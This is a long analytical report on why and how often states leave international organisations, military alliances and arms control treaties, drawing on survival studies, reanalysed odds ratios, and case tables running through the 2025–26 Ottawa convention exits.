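Contagion had by far the largest odds ratio in the reanalysis, at 21, but that figure applies only after an organisation's largest economy has left, which seldom happens. The 2026 brief describes contagion as "not the norm" among all exits, most of which involve one state with a particular complaint about one organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas still accept that the exit of a powerful state makes others more likely to follow.

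For example, suppose the largest economy leaves an organisation and twenty members remain. If each normally has a 0.048 per cent chance of leaving in a year, an odds ratio of 21 raises this to about 1 per cent. The chance that at least one of them leaves in the following year is then about 18 per cent, or between 6 and 46 per cent across the confidence interval. So even after the largest member leaves, probably no other member will follow within a year. Over several years, the risk could be considerably higher.

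The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) is the clearest case of a chain of exits. The United Kingdom left in 2012, and eight other states, including France, Belgium and Denmark, had followed by 2017. Each departure may have made membership less valuable to the remaining members, or the nine governments may have shared a low opinion of UNIDO from the start.

A shared grievance explains withdrawals from the International Whaling Commission better than the influence of earlier departures does. Disputes over quotas in 1959 and a ban on commercial whaling in 1982 led several whaling states to threaten to leave, and some did. Both explanations would produce exits close together in time, so the regression cannot separate them, and its odds ratio probably overstates how much one departure causes the next.

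Wider political upheaval can also cause clusters of withdrawals. Withdrawals peaked between 1935 and 1940, when the Axis powers and several other European and Latin American states left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization, and again between 1949 and 1952, when the Soviet Union and its allies left several global bodies.

A difficult exit by one state may also discourage other members from leaving. After the British referendum on leaving the European Union, public support for integration rose in other member states, where voters could watch the United Kingdom's difficult negotiations.

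### Nationalism, authority and public opinion

In 2019, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between nationalism or populism and withdrawal. They reject these as a general explanation, although many commentators attribute recent exits to them, and point out that nationalist governments are much more common than withdrawals. According to Good Authority, countries with populist leaders may complain more about international organisations but do not leave them at a higher rate.

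In an article dated 2022, Choi reached the opposite conclusion, that nationalism was an important driver of exit. The pair had already published a reply, *On IGO withdrawal by states vs leaders, and exogenous measures for inference* (2021). Its title indicates that the two sides disagreed about whether to study withdrawals by states or by individual leaders, and about whether the measures were exogenous, meaning that the decision to withdraw could not have influenced them.

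The existing test is too imprecise to settle whether nationalism affects withdrawal. The nationalism variable in the table records whether any party in the country, even one in opposition, stresses national or ethnic identity, so it could easily miss an effect of nationalists in government. The confidence interval is also wide, running from a 30 per cent reduction in the odds of exit to an increase of more than two and a half times. The data give good reason to doubt that nationalism is the main cause of exits over the past century, but not to conclude that it has no effect.

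Researchers also disagree about whether states are more likely to leave organisations with more power over them. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild argue that they are, having found that members were about twice as likely to leave if the organisation could bind them by majority vote. Exit was also more likely when states had delegated more tasks, such as monitoring and enforcement, to an independent secretariat, but only after the Cold War. Both effects were stronger for democracies, especially those whose preferences diverged from the other members'.

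Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals from it. They cite a 2024 study by Dijkstra and Ghassim that also found none, using three measures of authority and comparing organisations rather than individual members. The most consistent predictor in that study was again how far members' preferences differed. Majority voting was weakly associated with more withdrawals, but the association disappeared when Dijkstra and Ghassim changed the model.

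An organisation's overall authority is therefore a doubtful predictor of withdrawal. The narrower claim that states leave when others can outvote them has somewhat more support. It would also help explain why states with unusual preferences are more likely to leave, since they will lose more votes.

Leaders may have domestic reasons to announce a withdrawal even if nationalism doesn't predict one. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) ran four survey experiments in the United States during the first Trump administration. Democrats tended to oppose withdrawal from international organisations and Republicans to support it. Describing a withdrawal as good for the national interest made Americans more likely to favour it.

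The announcement also affected which candidates people chose, so a politician could use it to win votes. But a large share of the public valued staying in, even when the organisation was imperfect. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that people may be reluctant to give up what the country has already invested, or may prefer the status quo. The experiments cover one country during one presidency, and they measure support for leaving rather than whether governments leave.

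### The United States and the 66 bodies

How often the United States leaves depends heavily on the definition. The *ExitUS Dataset* includes any withdrawal of support and has more than 160 cases. Good Authority counts only 18 US withdrawals from formal organisations before 2026, the first in 1919. Formal exits therefore make up at most about one in nine of the ExitUS cases.

Eighteen exits by the United States is still a high number for one country. If it had belonged to 90 organisations throughout the period, its rate would be about 0.19 per cent per membership-year, roughly four times the average for all states. The true rate is probably higher, because the United States belonged to fewer organisations in the early decades.

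The presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 listed 66 international bodies. Only six are formal intergovernmental organisations, according to Good Authority. They include the International Tropical Timber Organization, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and a centre for the preservation of cultural property. About half of the 66 are UN bodies and agencies. Some of these, such as the United Nations University, do not have states as members, so the United States has no membership to give up. Most of the others are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes.

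Six formal exits would still be exceptional. The United States had never left more than two organisations in one year, and all states together average three or four exits a year. Six out of about 90 memberships is nearly 7 per cent, against a normal yearly rate of well under 1 per cent. A rate averaged over a century is little help in predicting a year like this, in which one government reviews all its commitments at once.

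In March 2026 von Borzyskowski and Vabulas still described the 66 withdrawals as announced plans, some of which the administration might reverse. Under a one-year notice period, an exit notified in January 2026 would take effect in January 2027. Two other departures had begun earlier. The United States had left the World Health Organization by March 2026, and its exit from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, takes effect on 31 December 2026. It has left UNESCO twice before and returned both times.

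The memorandum mostly listed smaller bodies in which the United States has less influence. It left out the United Nations itself, where the United States has a Security Council veto, and the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. This suggests that a powerful state is more likely to stay in organisations where it controls the outcome, although one list from one administration is weak evidence for a general rule.

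### When exits kill an organisation

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) tested how often one member's exit ends an organisation, using 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. They counted an organisation as dead if it had fewer than three members, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved its secretariat, but not if another organisation replaced or absorbed it. By these rules, 136 organisations died, about a quarter.

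Only 7 per cent of the organisations that died had previously lost a member through withdrawal, and only about 13 per cent of withdrawals were followed by the organisation's death at any later date. The study used a survival model to estimate the hazard of death in the year after a withdrawal, controlling for other influences such as the organisation's size, region and purpose.

They found that neither withdrawals in general nor the number of states leaving had a significant effect on an organisation's risk of dying. The estimates are very imprecise, however. For a withdrawal by any member, the hazard ratio is 1.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. Because that range includes both no effect and a sixfold increase, the published finding is best read as a lack of evidence that ordinary exits are fatal. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations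 Deadly?*, argued that the risk rises when a larger share of the members leaves.

Exits by founding members were more dangerous. An organisation's hazard of death was 5.3 times as high in the year after a founder left (interval 1.4 to 20). Since about 0.7 per cent of organisations die in a typical year, this would raise the risk to nearly 4 per cent. A founder's exit may weaken an organisation's legitimacy, but founders may also leave because the organisation is already failing. Two founders of the International Tin Council, the United States and Brazil, did not sign its new agreement in 1982. At the time, new technology was reducing demand for tin, and producers outside the council were flooding the market. By 1985 the council could no longer support the price, and it closed in 1990.

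Surprisingly, exits by economically powerful states were associated with a lower risk of an organisation's death. Of the 51 organisations that lost such a member, only five died. The researchers suggest that the shock can prompt reform or unite the remaining members. When the United States announced its exit from UNIDO in 1995, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget, cut its staff and restructured. The United Kingdom and Germany then decided to stay because of the reforms, although Britain later left.

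There are good reasons to doubt that losing a powerful member protects an organisation. The model estimates a hazard ratio of practically zero, which usually means that no organisation in the data died in the year after such an exit. With so few cases, the estimate is not a credible measure of the effect. Organisations that die young also rarely last long enough to lose a powerful member, so few of them are in the group that has lost one.

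Exits that ended in a return were also associated with longer survival of the organisation, and permanent exits with a somewhat higher risk of its death. This finding has the same problem, because a state can rejoin an organisation only if the organisation still exists.

Individual cases suggest that the leaver's share of the activity affects whether an organisation survives, but does not decide it. Australia produced 30 per cent of the world's bauxite, the ore from which aluminium comes, when it announced in 1991 that it was leaving the International Bauxite Association. The association lost money and market power, and its members later dissolved it. Australia was close to being a pivotal state, meaning a member whose departure alone would defeat the purpose of the agreement. The International Coffee Organization survived when the United States left in 1993, although observers in the 1980s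 had thought the country equally important to that organisation because it bought a quarter of the world's coffee imports. The United States rejoined in 2005.

Survival is also a low standard, because an organisation that holds one full meeting every ten years counts as surviving even if it achieves almost nothing. An organisation can also remain active but lose control of the behaviour it was set up to regulate. The International Whaling Commission survived Japan's departure, and the remaining members were more united against whaling than before, but its ban on commercial whaling no longer applied to Japan.

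## Survival studies of military alliances

The regressions on international organisations used the change in a state's power from the year before, but a government deciding whether to leave an agreement is more likely to compare its current position with its position when it signed.

Military alliances allow that comparison. An alliance is a written agreement between states to cooperate militarily, for instance by defending each other or by staying neutral if one of them goes to war. Each has a known signing date, and yearly data on states' power and political institutions go back to 1816, so researchers can track each member's strength and form of government from the signing until the alliance ends. Power also matters more directly to alliances than to most treaties, because much of what a member gets from an alliance is its allies' strength.

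### How 304 alliances ended

Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, followed 304 bilateral alliances signed between 1816 and 1989, excluding pacts that promised only non-aggression. They also separated the ways an alliance can end, because one that expires on its agreed date is not evidence that states break their commitments.

| How the alliance ended | Alliances | Average length in years |
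|---|---|---|
| Violation | 105 | 8.8 |
| Renegotiation | 75 | 14.3 |
| Reached its scheduled end | 47 | 7.9 |
| A member lost its independence | 33 | 11.2 |
| Still in force in 2001, or replaced with the same main obligations | 44 | – |

Leeds and Savun counted an alliance as ending in violation if a member broke a major provision or abrogated the treaty before its scheduled end. They counted it as ending in renegotiation if the two states replaced or amended the treaty so that their main wartime obligations changed. Poland's alliance with Britain ended through a third category, loss of independence, because Germany invaded Poland in 1939. But when the conqueror was the ally, as when Germany annexed Austria in 1938, they counted a violation.

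Violated alliances lasted slightly longer on average than those that ran their course. The length of an alliance is therefore a poor measure of how faithfully its members kept it, although several earlier studies used it as one.

Leeds and Savun's figures imply a violation rate of roughly 2.7 per cent a year, which is the 105 violations in the table divided by the 3,878 yearly observations in their regressions. The table alone gives a higher rate. The 260 alliances that ended lasted 9.3 years on average, or about 2,400 alliance-years in total, which gives 4.3 per cent a year. The averages for the separate kinds of ending imply a longer average life of about 10.6 years, which lowers the rate to 3.8 per cent. This rate of about 4 per cent is an upper bound, because it leaves out the years that the other 44 alliances lasted, which the regressions include.

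Even an annual violation rate of 2.7 per cent is far above the rates for treaties in general. Either of an alliance's two members can violate it, so the rate per member is about 1.35 per cent a year, or one violation in 74 membership-years. Unilateral exits from multilateral treaties ranged from one in 1,000 to one in 4,300 membership-years.

The two rates measure different things, however. The alliance rate combines broken promises, most of which a treaty register would miss, with early abrogations, some of which may have been lawful. It therefore overstates how often states formally withdraw from alliances. States that want to escape a security commitment may often break it without giving notice, which would help explain why security treaties had such a low exit rate in Schmidt's data.

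### The competing-risks model

To find out what came before these endings, Leeds and Savun used a competing-risks model, a form of survival analysis for things that can end in more than one way. Each alliance starts a clock on the day of signature and adds one observation to the data for every year it lasts. Throughout that time it is at risk of all four endings, and each ending has its own hazard. For a given ending, the hazard at age t is

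h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard for an alliance of age t. Each x is 1 if a condition, such as a change in power, is present and 0 if it is absent, and each b measures the effect of that condition. The hazard ratio for a condition is exp(b). In the model of violation, for example, b for a change in power is 0.934, so the hazard ratio is about 2.5. An alliance that has been through such a change is therefore about two and a half times as likely to end in violation in a given year as a similar alliance that hasn't.

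To estimate b, the model compares each violated alliance with all the alliances that were still in force at the same age. If the violated ones had more often been through a power change, b is positive. Older alliances have had more time for their members' power to change, so without matching on age, a power change might appear to predict violation only because both become more likely as the years pass. An alliance that ends in some other way drops out of the comparison on that date as a censored case.

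The model assumes that the different endings are independent after controlling for the measured conditions. This is doubtful because, as Leeds and Savun point out, a government about to abandon an alliance can use the threat to get better terms. The alliance then counts as renegotiated, and the data do not show how close it came to violation.

### Coding changes in power and institutions

Leeds and Savun measured power with an index from the Correlates of War project that combines six components into each state's share of the world total. They divided a state's share in each year by its share in the year it signed. If either member's share had risen or fallen by more than 10 per cent, they coded the alliance as having had a power change. A state that signed with 5 per cent of world power would meet this threshold if its share later fell to 4.4 per cent or rose to 5.6 per cent.

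The threshold is low and, by the paper's own account, arbitrary, but thresholds from 5 to 30 per cent led to the same conclusions. A more serious limitation is that the test counts rises and falls in power alike, on the theory that a weaker state is a less useful ally and a stronger one has less need of allies. The results therefore can't show whether declining states are the ones that leave alliances, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue for international organisations.

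The data on political institutions came from Polity IV, which scores each state on two 11-point scales, one for democracy and one for autocracy. A shift of at least two points by either member since signing counted as institutional change, and thresholds of one and three points led to the same conclusions. A revolution would normally qualify and a moderate reform might, but an election that only replaces the government would not. States in the middle of a transition have no score, so the analysis may omit some of the most unstable years.

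An alliance does not count as ended in these data just because a member's regime changed. Counting it that way would have made the link between regime change and termination partly true by definition. In 1917 the Soviet government declared that it was abrogating all of Russia's alliances, so they count as ended. In 1991 the Russian government promised to continue the Soviet Union's agreements, so those alliances count as still in force.

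The model has two other measures of change. The first is whether a member's external threat had fallen by more than 30 per cent since signing. External threat is the combined power of the neighbours and major powers that had no alliance with the member and whose foreign policy differed considerably from its own. The second is whether either member formed an alliance with an outside state during the year.

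### What came before early endings

The next table gives the rise in the hazard for each change. The first column of figures combines violation and renegotiation, and the other two show them separately.

| Change | Either early ending | Violation | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member's power changed | +88% | +154% | +30%* |
| A member's institutions changed | +53% | +76% | +15%* |
| External threat fell | +62% | +37%* | +67%* |
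| A member formed a new outside alliance | +226% | +119% | +520% |

*Not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

The published version, Leeds and Savun's *Terminating Alliances* (2007), concentrated on violation. *Previous commitments & future promises* (Kimball and Alatassi 2009) gives its figures as 152 per cent for a change in power, 77 per cent for a change in institutions and 128 per cent for a new outside alliance. These are close to the working paper's results for violation. The working paper's main figures of 88 and 53 per cent are much lower only because they also cover renegotiation, which changes in power and institutions hardly predict.

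A change in power is a fairly well-supported predictor of violation, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The standard error in the working paper implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to about 360 per cent for the increase in the hazard. The result for institutions is weaker, with an interval of 4 to nearly 200 per cent.

The other two results are less reliable than they look. Leeds and Savun call the 226 per cent figure for new alliances "probably misleading", because a state that has already decided to leave one partner will look for another. The new alliance may therefore result from that decision rather than cause it. Reduced threat was significant only at the 30 per cent threshold, and the 2007 abstract no longer lists it among the changes that make violation more likely.

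War could also explain part of the result for power, because a major war redistributes power and breaks alliances at the same time. The models have no variable for war.

For a rough forecast, suppose half of all alliance-years came after a power change. An average violation rate of 2.7 per cent a year would then split into about 1.5 per cent without a change and 3.9 per cent after one. If nothing else ended the alliance first, its chance of going ten years without a violation would be about 86 per cent without a power change and 67 per cent after one.

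### What made violation less likely

Alliances with democratic members were violated less often. Leeds and Savun estimate that the hazard of violation was 55 per cent lower, and their coefficient implies that this is the effect of one democratic member. If the effect compounds, an alliance between two democracies would have about a fifth of the risk of one between two autocracies. Their explanation is that elected leaders find it harder to change policy abruptly and that voters can punish them for breaking agreements.

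This seems to conflict with the finding that democracies leave treaties and international organisations more often than other states. Both results could be true if democracies tend to end unwanted commitments by the rules, while autocracies more often break theirs. Nobody has tested this explanation on a single set of agreements.

Nieman and Gibler, in a guest post for the blog Political Violence at a Glance, argue that democracies seem to be better allies only because their commitments are rarely tested. Democracies tend to be in peaceful regions, where allies seldom need to ask for help. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* also attributes reliability to the strategic setting and to opportunities to renege. The objection applies to Leeds and Savun's model, which measures whether threat has fallen since signing but not how dangerous the region was to begin with.

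Two other features were associated with fewer violations. Alliances between a major and a minor power had a 59 per cent lower hazard, possibly because each side gets something different, such as protection in return for political support. Alliances that also covered non-military matters, such as trade or territorial settlements, had a 62 per cent lower hazard. A state that breaks such an agreement may lose the other benefits as well.

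Alliances that needed ratification were no less likely to end in violation than those made by executive agreement or an exchange of notes. An agreed duration didn't affect the likelihood of violation either, but it made renegotiation 168 per cent more likely.

Alliances with closer peacetime military coordination were more likely to be violated, contrary to what Leeds and Savun expected. They graded coordination as none, moderate or high, and each step up roughly doubled the hazard of violation. Ambitious agreements may break down over their details. In 1980, for example, Syria and Libya agreed to complete military integration but soon quarrelled over how to do it. States may also ask for joint bases and commands when they already distrust each other. Leeds and Anac (2005), in *Alliance Institutionalization and Alliance Performance*, likewise found no evidence that highly coordinated or more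 formal alliances were more reliable in war.

The same problem affects all the results on alliance design. States choose the terms of their alliances, so governments that are already friendly may be more likely to add trade provisions, and their friendship rather than the provisions may keep the alliance together.

States may also keep commitments because they fear losing future partners, but the evidence for this is mixed. According to Kimball and Alatassi, a 2008 study by Gibler found that leaders who had violated an alliance were less likely to form new ones. Kimball and Alatassi checked this with 60 states whose earlier alliances had ended before 1950. Of the 18 states responsible for a violation, 17 formed another alliance after 1949, compared with 31 of the 42 others. The test is crude, since a single alliance at any time in the next half-century counted, but it suggests that violators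 are not shut out permanently.

### Regime change and changes of government

Earlier research disagreed about whether regime change is related to the end of an alliance. In a 1997 study of alliances from 1816 to 1984, D. Scott Bennett found no statistically significant relationship. He divided each alliance into five-year periods and tested whether a regime change and a termination fell in the same period. Leeds and Savun instead measured change since signing, used yearly data and separated violation from other endings.

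Each of these differences could have produced the new result. If a regime change in year four leads to a break in year eight, Bennett's method would put the two in different periods. Combining all endings would also dilute an effect confined to violation, and in the 2006 results institutional change had no clear effect on renegotiation. But nobody has shown which difference was responsible. The evidence for the effect is moderate at best, because it appears under one design and not another, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

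In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001 and identified cases in which a new leader drew support from different social groups than the previous leader had. According to Kimball and Alatassi, such a change made violation nearly four times as likely in non-democracies. It had no detectable effect in democracies, even when a different party took power.

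This finding may help explain why a shift of government between left, centre and right had no clear effect on exit from international organisations. That test combined democracies and autocracies, so if changes of government matter only in autocracies, the estimated average effect would be small and uncertain. Confirming this explanation would require testing the two groups separately.

The type of political change therefore matters more for forecasting than whether any change has occurred. A new ruling coalition in an autocracy is stronger evidence that the state will abandon a commitment than an ordinary transfer of power in a democracy, which is weak evidence. But even if a hazard of 2 or 3 per cent a year rose fourfold, the alliance would be more likely than not to survive the following year.

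### Promises that fall due in war

Many alliances require a member to act only if a particular event occurs, usually an attack on its ally. Until then it may have to do little, so it can remain in the alliance for decades without revealing whether it would fight. Studies of alliance termination can't measure whether members would fight, so researchers have instead recorded what allies did when wars began.

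*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, cites two studies from 1980 which found that states joined their allies in only 27 and 23 per cent of cases. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) first checked what each treaty required. Many promised only consultation or neutrality, and others applied only to particular enemies or regions. Judged by those terms, states kept their commitments 74.5 per cent of the time between 1816 and 1944.

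The treaty behind the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance, limited the United States' obligation to cases of communist aggression, so it did not require American help for Pakistan, another member, against India in 1971. A count based only on membership and fighting would record a broken promise. The case is still complicated, because a separate 1959 agreement did commit the United States to Pakistan's defence.

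Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that changes in power also strongly predicted broken promises in the same period, as did changes in how a state made policy. Major powers and non-democracies were more likely to violate their commitments.

This result is not fully independent of the termination study, because both use alliance data from the same research project and their periods overlap from 1816 to 1944. Morrow's 1991 study gives some separate support. According to Leeds and Savun, it found that states were more likely to end alliances in five-year periods when their power was changing.

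All these wartime figures have a selection problem. Attackers prefer victims whose allies won't fight, so wars test unreliable alliances more often than reliable ones. Johnson and Wolford (2022), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, treated a recent shift in military capabilities as a sign to challengers that an alliance had become less reliable. They found that such alliances were worse at deterring disputes, although the disputes that did occur were less likely to escalate. Allies therefore probably kept a smaller share of their promises in war than they would have if wars had tested alliances at random.

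This bias depends on an adversary choosing when to activate the promise. It would be much weaker in an agreement that required members to act when, say, the price of a commodity fell below a set level.

### Lower reliability after 1945

The 74.5 per cent figure covers wars only up to 1944, and estimates that include later wars are lower. Storm describes a 2018 study by Berkemeier and Fuhrmann that applied a similar method to the years 1816 to 2003. The study found that states honoured 50 per cent of all alliance commitments and 41 per cent of commitments to defend an ally.

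The decline was concentrated after 1945. War activated 59 defence commitments before then and 43 afterwards. Storm's percentages imply that allies honoured 36 of the first group and 6 of the second, a fall from 61 to 14 per cent. In the data, the United States has no honoured commitments after 1945.

Alliances probably did not become this unreliable. The method counts a defence commitment as honoured only if the ally joined the war with at least 1,000 troops or suffered at least 100 battle deaths. An ally that gives lesser support, such as weapons, bases or a show of force, is counted as violating its commitment even if that support helps to end the conflict. In the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, for example, the United States took military measures in support of Taiwan but did not enter the fighting. American defence treaties of the period typically require each party only to "act to meet the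 common danger" through its constitutional processes, so the treaty with Taiwan may not have required more.

In other cases, a state could not honour all its commitments. The United States had defence commitments to both Honduras and El Salvador when they fought each other in 1969. If each commitment counts as a separate case, the United States could not have kept both. NATO invoked its mutual defence clause for the only time in its history after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the data exclude this because the attacker was not a state.

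According to Storm, war activated only 19 per cent of the defence alliances in force between 1945 and 2003, compared with 53 per cent in the earlier period. The count omits the alliances that deterred attack most successfully, so Storm recommends case studies that examine each treaty's wording and include support short of war. These would give a fairer picture but rely more on the researcher's judgement, and any ally that had sent some weapons could claim to have kept its word.

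The most recent estimate, from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), is between the extremes. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* collects updated data for about two hundred years, compares several coding rules, and estimates that allies fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war and violated about one-third. Reliability was again lower after 1945, especially in alliances with three or more members, but a few closely related cases account for the low figure in that group. Two-thirds is therefore a better starting point than 14 per cent, although the lower reliability after 1945 is some reason to expect less.

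Allies can break their commitments in peacetime or when a war requires them to act. Kimball and Alatassi count 66 violated alliances, and only 15 of those violations happened during a war. If a similar proportion holds in Leeds and Savun's data, peacetime violations end about 2 per cent of alliances a year. An alliance would then have an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without a peacetime violation. If war broke out at that point, there would be a two-thirds chance that its members honoured it, so the overall chance of the alliance lasting ten years and then being honoured would be about 54 per cent.

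That figure is only an illustration, because it combines different samples and treats the two stages as independent. The stages are probably linked, since a shift in power raises the risk at both. An alliance should do considerably better than 54 per cent if its members have kept roughly the same power since signing, and worse if they have not.

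## The record of arms control withdrawals

States rarely leave arms control treaties. There are too few exits for the kind of regressions that researchers have run on alliances and international organisations, so most of the evidence consists of individual cases.

The table below lists fourteen exits from the main arms control treaties since the First World War. It is not complete, because states may also have left minor agreements that attracted little attention.

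| Treaty | State | Notice | Took effect | Stated reason | What had changed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Japan | 29 Dec 1934 | 31 Dec 1936 | It wanted the same limits as Britain and the United States | Conquest of Manchuria; opponents of naval limits gained influence |
| Anglo-German Naval Agreement (1935) | Germany | 28 Apr 1939 | At once | British "encirclement" | Britain guaranteed Poland's independence |
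| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | North Korea | 10 Jan 2003 | 11 Jan 2003 (disputed) | American threats and pressure from inspectors | The US accused it of secretly enriching uranium and halted fuel aid |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | United States | 13 Dec 2001 | 13 Jun 2002 | Missile threats from other states and from terrorists | New president; attacks of 11 September |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | United States | 2 Feb 2019 | 2 Aug 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned missile | New president; growth of China's missile force |
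| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | United States | 22 May 2020 | 22 Nov 2020 | Russia restricted observation flights | Long dispute over the restrictions |
| Open Skies Treaty | Russia | 18 Jun 2021 | 18 Dec 2021 | The other members might pass flight data to Washington | The United States had left |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | Russia | Jun 2023 | 7 Nov 2023 | NATO's enlargement | Full-scale war in Ukraine; Finland joined NATO |
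| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Lithuania | 6 Sep 2024 | 6 Mar 2025 | It needed a full range of defensive weapons | Russia invaded Ukraine and used cluster munitions |
| Ottawa landmine convention (1997) | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 Jun 2025 | 27 Dec 2025 | Greater military threat from Russia | Same invasion |
| Ottawa landmine convention | Finland | 10 Jul 2025 | 10 Jan 2026 | It had to prepare for large-scale war | Same invasion |
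| Ottawa landmine convention | Poland | 20 Aug 2025 | 20 Feb 2026 | Staying gave its enemies an advantage | Same invasion |

Two of these exits may not have been lawful. The Anglo-German agreement had no exit clause, and Hitler renounced it anyway. North Korea first gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended the notice after 89 days, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 2003 it claimed that only one day of the three-month notice period was left. The other members have never settled whether North Korea is still a party.

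The table leaves out expired treaties and suspensions. Russia has used suspension as a substitute for withdrawal, for instance in 2023, when it stopped taking part in the New START nuclear treaty without formally leaving.

States gave seven of the fourteen withdrawal notices in the 87 years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the other seven in the three and a half years after it. Russia gave one of the later seven, and five of its neighbours gave the other six.

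### Shares and yearly rates

The next table compares the larger treaties, including three that no state had left by the end of 2025.

| Treaty | Members before the first exit | Exits | Share of members | Membership-years | Exits per 100 membership-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | about 190 | 1 | 0.5% | 8,800 | 0.01 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | about 125* | 0 | 0% | 7,000 | 0 |
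| Biological Weapons Convention | 189* | 0 | 0% | 7,000 | 0 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193* | 0 | 0% | 5,000 | 0 |
| Ottawa landmine convention | 166 | 5 | 3.0% | 4,140 | 0.12 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 112 | 1 | 0.9% | 1,500 | 0.07 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 30 | 1 | 3.3% | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 34 | 2 | 5.9% | 800 | 0.25 |

*Members at the end of 2025.

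The Ottawa figure is the sum of each state's time as a party, up to 5 December 2026, using dates from the entry *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The other membership-year figures are rounded estimates up to the end of 2025, based on approximate joining dates.

The Ottawa convention had 166 members before the exits, according to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Five states left and Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, which leaves 162, the official total in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty* (2026). Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) still listed 162 members on 3 December 2026, with no further departures.

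The eight treaties lost ten members in about 35,000 membership-years, or one per 3,500 membership-years. That rate is near the low end of the range for unilateral exits from treaties in general. It is also consistent with Schmidt's data, in which a small share of security treaties had lost a member.

This average combines two groups of treaties with very different withdrawal rates. The four treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons lost one member in about 28,000 membership-years. The four on conventional weapons and military transparency lost nine in about 7,400, a rate more than thirty times as high.

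One likely reason is that most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never wanted nuclear weapons, so they give up little by staying. Their continued membership lowers the average withdrawal rate but is poor evidence of what the few states that might want a bomb would do. Many more states could imagine using landmines. For a treaty that restricts something its members want, the higher rate is probably the better starting point.

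The four smallest treaties look far more fragile. The Washington Naval Treaty lost one of its five members, or 20 per cent, when Japan left. The Anglo-German, Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties each lost one of two. In all four cases a single exit ended the treaty for everybody, even in the Washington treaty, because its terms provided that notice from any one member terminated it for all.

### One invasion and six exits

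No state left the Ottawa convention in its first 23 years (about 3,360 membership-years), even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Five states have left in the roughly 780 membership-years since February 2022, a rate of 0.64 per cent a year.

Lithuania was the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its parliament approved the withdrawal in July 2024, and the government gave notice in September. The convention's *Statement of the President of the 12MSP on Lithuania’s Deposit of Instrument* (2024) called it the first withdrawal from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, one that bans a weapon because of the harm it does to civilians.

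The exit took effect on 6 March 2025. Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly announced that they would recommend leaving the Ottawa convention (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April, and all five governments gave notice within 54 days of each other that summer.

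Independent decisions are very unlikely to have produced this pattern. If each of about 165 members had a 0.12 per cent chance of leaving each year, the convention would lose one member every five years on average. The chance of five or more leaving in any given year would be about one in 440,000.

Geography explains the pattern much better. All six NATO members with a land border with Russia belonged to the Ottawa convention, and five of them left. Together the six had about 24 membership-years after the invasion, so their exit rate was around 20 per cent a year, while no other member left. That rate is probably too high for forecasting, because the group was chosen after seeing who left. Still, it shows that an average for all members can badly understate the risk for those most exposed to a shock.

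Norway, the sixth neighbour, faced the same threat from Russia but stayed in the mine ban treaty. It had less military need for mines because its border with Russia is short and lies in the far north, and it was more politically attached to the ban because it had hosted the conference that adopted the treaty.

A regional shock can cause several exits because neighbours often share an enemy and a military problem, and because they coordinate. Lithuania mentioned extensive consultations with its regional partners in its notice (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2025). Leaving together may also have been politically easier, since no government had to take all the criticism. The other members expressed "regret" in their final report that December. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this was too weak, according to Abramson.

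Lithuania's earlier exit from the cluster munitions convention may have made the later exits easier, but the common threat would have given all five states sufficient reason to leave without it. The same threat led to only one exit from that convention because the other four states had never joined it.

For forecasting, it is therefore better to treat the five Ottawa exits as one event that affected a group of exposed members than as five separate decisions. Schmidt's method would probably class them as unilateral, because the convention stayed in force for the other members, but a model that treated them as independent would give them far too much weight as evidence.

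### Extraordinary events in practice

The Non-Proliferation, Anti-Ballistic Missile, INF and Conventional Armed Forces treaties all contain an extraordinary-events clause, which governments have used for very different complaints. In 1993 North Korea cited an American military exercise with South Korea and a demand by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to examine two suspected waste sites. In 2001 the United States cited missile programmes in states outside the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 2019 it cited a Russian breach of the INF Treaty, and in 2023 Russia cited NATO's growth.

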